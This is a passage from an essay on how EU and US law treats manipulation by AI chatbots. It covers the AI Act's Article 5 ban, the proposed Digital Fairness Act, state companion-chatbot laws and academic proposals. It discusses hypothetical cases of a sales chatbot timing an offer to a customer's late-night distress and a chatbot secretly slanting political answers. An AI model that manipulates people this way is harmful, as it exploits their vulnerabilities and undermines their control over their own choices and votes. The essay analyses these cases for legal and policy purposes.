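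The EU is still putting parts of the system in place. The Brussels Times' *New EU political ad repository targets transparency after regulation takes effect* (2026) reports that a pilot version of a public archive of the notices opened for voluntary use on 12 October 2026. Such an archive helps opponents reply, because they can see what others are telling voters. On 4 November, the commissioner responsible met companies and campaigners to review early experience with the regulation.

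The regulation would probably cover a campaign's texting chatbot, since it applies to messages sent by any means on behalf of a political party or candidate. It is less clear whether the regulation would cover a company's own chatbot if the company slanted its answers. A message from anyone else counts as political advertising only if it is both likely and designed to influence a vote. A secret instruction to favour one party would be good evidence of design, unlike a slant that emerged by accident in training.

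### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits some manipulation outright. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* notes that the ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The main provision, Article 5(1)(a), covers a case only if all of these elements are present:

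1. Somebody sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. As a result, they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
5. The decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

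The European Commission's first draft of the EU AI Act's ban on manipulation covered only subliminal techniques, which people cannot consciously perceive. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes how the European Parliament had manipulative and deceptive techniques added, and explains that the ban applies even without intent to manipulate. That matters for systems that learn to manipulate people because their training rewards clicks or approval.

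The third element excludes the armchair offer because the chatbot timed the offer for when tiredness and distress had already impaired the customer's ability to decide, rather than causing the impairment itself. A second provision, Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit existing vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It might protect a customer who was deeply in debt. Insomnia and a broken marriage do not obviously fit any of the three categories, so the offer could be outside both provisions.

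Both provisions also require significant harm, which a good armchair at a fair price is unlikely to cause. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the ban are not binding, as the law firm Wiggin points out. According to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the systems listed as unlikely to cause significant harm include companion chatbots that make people more engaged without manipulative or deceptive practices. Under the guidelines, personalised advertising is not manipulative in itself.

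The harm condition fits elections poorly. If a chatbot deceives someone into voting for a different candidate, she loses no money and suffers no injury. Any harm falls on the electorate as a whole and depends on many other people being deceived in the same way. A lawyer could argue that this is significant harm to a "group of persons", which the article allows for, but would first have to prove that the deception changed a meaningful number of votes.

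The condition is reasonable, since without it the ban might cover nearly any effective advertisement. But with it, the article works best against flagrant cases, such as a chatbot that cheats someone out of her savings, and does little about small effects spread over millions of people.

The AI Act also requires companies that build the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Most of them follow a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, that explains how. The code's safety chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess, including harmful manipulation, which it describes as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. The description mentions personalised targeting, long conversations and influence that people can't detect.

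OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. OpenAI therefore has to assess manipulation in Europe even though it dropped persuasion from its own list of tracked risks. The code requires companies to define an acceptable level of risk and stay below it, but largely lets them choose that level.

The Commission has been able to fine developers of these models since August 2026. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules under which each of six investigative steps would restart the five-year deadline for imposing a fine, up to a limit of ten years. A long deadline is useful for harms that may take years to measure.

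### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act to replace the 2005 directive on sales tactics. The Commission explains in the opening memorandum of its *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) that the old rules predate personalisation and the data economy. An earlier review had found that some companies use personalised targeting to exploit consumers' vulnerabilities, according to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission consults on Digital Fairness Act* (2025).

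EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes a proposed EU law that would prohibit any online interface "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" and ban a list of specific tricks in all circumstances. The Commission could add to the list without a new law, and could itself fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover in some cross-border cases. The European Parliament and the EU's member governments still have to agree on a text, and the rules would start to apply 12 months after it came into force.

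The proposal keeps the general average-consumer test but rewrites the exception for vulnerable people. The 2005 directive recognises vulnerability due to infirmity, age or credulity, and the new text would add any misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the recognition that anyone's circumstances can make them vulnerable.

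Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who works for European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, is less satisfied. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, she argues that exhaustion, loneliness or money worries can change how anyone responds to a sales pitch. A company can profit from these states long before they become severe. Her objection applies to the armchair case, where a court that found the separation serious enough would judge the offer by its effect on people in that position, but would still expect a merely tired customer to be as circumspect as everyone else.

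The Commission's impact assessment favoured a more direct solution, a ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out that this ban does not appear in the proposal. A narrower ban remains on using profiles to target minors, or to target anyone on the basis of sensitive data. The armchair offer might break even this rule, because a record of someone's sleep problems could count as health data.

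The proposal mostly requires companies to provide an off switch for features that encourage compulsive use, including autoplay and some interactions with AI. Domínguez de Olazábal compares this to cookie banners, which were supposed to give people control over their data but mainly gave them more boxes to click. The Commission rejected the alternative of switching such features off by default, partly because it would disrupt companies' business and consumers' experience. *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, likewise warns that careless rules could deprive people of the benefits of engaging design.

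The European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* reports that Apple, Google, TikTok and other technology companies objected to the Act as a whole, telling the Commission that existing law already covers these harms. Domínguez de Olazábal accepts that it often does, but argues that the practices have spread anyway because regulators had to prove unfairness separately in each case. A list of banned practices removes that burden only for practices already identified.

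### Disclosure laws in American states

American states have mostly tried to make sure people know when they are talking to a machine. Since 2019, California has prohibited using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity to sell them something or influence their vote. Anyone using a bot can comply by clearly saying that it is one. The law would therefore not stop the furniture shop, whose customer knows she is talking to a chatbot. In experiments, labeling AI messages has not made them less persuasive.

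Newer laws cover companion chatbots, which are designed for friendship or emotional support. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires these chatbots to remind users that they are not talking to a human at least every three hours of continuous conversation, and to respond properly to signs of suicidal thoughts. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires similar safeguards, adds protections for minors, and lets people harmed by a violation sue. Before passing California's bill, legislators removed a requirement that operators prevent their chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do.

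Utah has gone furthest in addressing the problem in the armchair example, though only for mental health chatbots. Since May 2025, the state has barred their makers from using what people say to decide whether to show them an advertisement, which product to advertise or how to present it. A chatbot covered by that law could not legally have used the customer's remarks about her marriage to decide when to advertise to her. Courts have not decided whether a broader version would survive a challenge based on *Sorrell*.

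### Proposals to replace the assumption

Ryan Calo, a law professor, foresaw much of the problem in *Digital Market Manipulation* (2014). Sellers have long exploited common weaknesses, for example by charging €9.99 instead of €10. Calo argued that companies with enough data could find each individual's weaknesses and choose when to exploit them. In one of his examples, a man trying to avoid snacks gets a text from the nearest doughnut shop just when he is about to give in. Calo suggested that companies set up ethics boards to review their experiments on customers, and offer paid versions of free services to reduce their reliance on advertising.

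*Online Manipulation* (2019), by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, gives a different account of what is wrong with such practices. It defines manipulation as hidden influence that targets and exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making. On their view, manipulation wrongs people by undermining their control over their own choices, even if they end up with a good product. Existing laws mostly depend on a financial or other measurable loss, which is why the armchair offer is so hard to catch. The paper recommends limiting surveillance and personalisation and helping people understand how the influence works.

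One way to act on these ideas is to require companies to be loyal to their users. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, has argued that companies that hold a lot of personal information should owe people duties like those of doctors and lawyers. In 2021, Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog developed this into a duty not to use people's data, or design a service, against the interests of those who trust the company. Under this duty, a company's AI assistant could still recommend an armchair, but it could not wait to do so until the customer was most vulnerable.

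Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that a company funded by advertising cannot serve its users faithfully while also serving its shareholders. Supporters of a legal duty to serve users faithfully can reply that this conflict is a reason to impose the duty, because it would force companies to change how they make money. They would still need to explain how a court should decide what a user's interests are when she wants both to buy an armchair and to save money.

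The Digital Fairness Act contains a limited version of the duty for AI agents that can buy things for people. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that users could let such an agent complete purchases without asking them. But if the agent's provider receives payment for proposing a purchase, or has any other conflict of interest, the agent would have to disclose this and get the user's confirmation every time.

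The rule gives companies a reason to avoid conflicts, since an agent without them can act without interrupting anyone. But when a conflict exists, the rule again depends on the user's judgement. The e-book trial suggests that this may not protect her much, because a warning and labels made little difference there.

Legislators could instead prohibit companies from making certain predictions. The AI Act already bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. EDRi, in *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026), wants the law to presume that addictive design is unfair when it relies on emotional profiling. A ban on inferring distress or fatigue to sell things would apply to the furniture shop.

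A system can exploit a customer's distress without identifying it. A program trained on thousands of sales might learn that customers who send short messages after midnight spend more, without ever labelling them "distressed". A ban on applying that label would not cover such a program. Regulators could instead require companies to send a share of their offers at random times, then check whether offers sent at times the system chose led to more returns and complaints.

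Human rights lawyers have proposed relying on the right to freedom of thought. International law protects this right absolutely, so governments cannot weigh it against other interests as they can with freedom of speech. In a 2021 report, Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, argued that the right includes freedom from improper alteration of one's thoughts. The lawyer Susie Alegre made a similar case for a wider audience in *Freedom to Think* (2022).

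An absolute right cannot cover every hidden influence, because then background music in shops would violate it. Courts would have to reserve it for extreme cases, and the midnight offer would almost certainly not qualify. The right may be more useful as an argument for passing specific laws than as a claim a customer could rely on in court.

### Paternalism, vagueness and control of speech

Critics object that such rules treat adults as incapable of running their own lives. The customer may have wanted an armchair for years and be glad of the discount at any hour. But a rule that stops the shop from timing its offer would restrict her very little, because she could still look for the armchair and buy it at midnight. Cooling-off periods also restrict buyers very little, since people who are happy with a purchase can keep it. The objection is stronger against rules that stop people from getting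 information or services they want, such as a ban on emotional conversations with chatbots.

Vagueness is a more serious problem. A charity that shows a hungry child and plays sad music is trying to make people feel something before they think, and many people would not call that manipulation. If companies can't tell in advance what a law prohibits, cautious ones may drop useful services while others risk being caught. Lists of banned practices and rules about what data a company may use both help. Lawmakers could also focus on what a company was trying to do, because an instruction to find customers at their weakest is far easier to judge than the resulting message.

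Some vagueness is unavoidable, and consumer law has long worked with terms like "reasonable" and "unfair". DSA Observatory's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) proposes a similarly broad standard, under which a company would breach professional diligence by exploiting the imbalance of information and power between itself and its users. This standard could cover tactics that don't exist yet, but companies wouldn't know exactly what it meant until courts had ruled on it.

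The most serious objection is that a government with the power to punish manipulation could use that power against its opponents. An official who dislikes a campaign can always claim it exploits voters' fears. The danger is greater with AI because chatbots seem to persuade largely through facts and arguments, so a regulator who tried to reduce their effect could end up restricting ordinary political argument.

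Defenders of regulation can answer that a law can restrict how campaigns use AI without letting officials judge the content of political messages. It can require campaigns to disclose that they use AI and keep a public record of what their chatbots say, or forbid the chatbots to pretend to be human, and apply the same rules to every party. The German figures show that even neutral rules can hurt some parties more than others, but rules like these give officials much less room to choose which ones. Commercial rules carry less of this risk, since stopping a shop from timing its offers to a customer's worst moments doesn't put a political party at a disadvantage. Lawmakers can therefore reasonably restrict commercial persuasion more than political persuasion.
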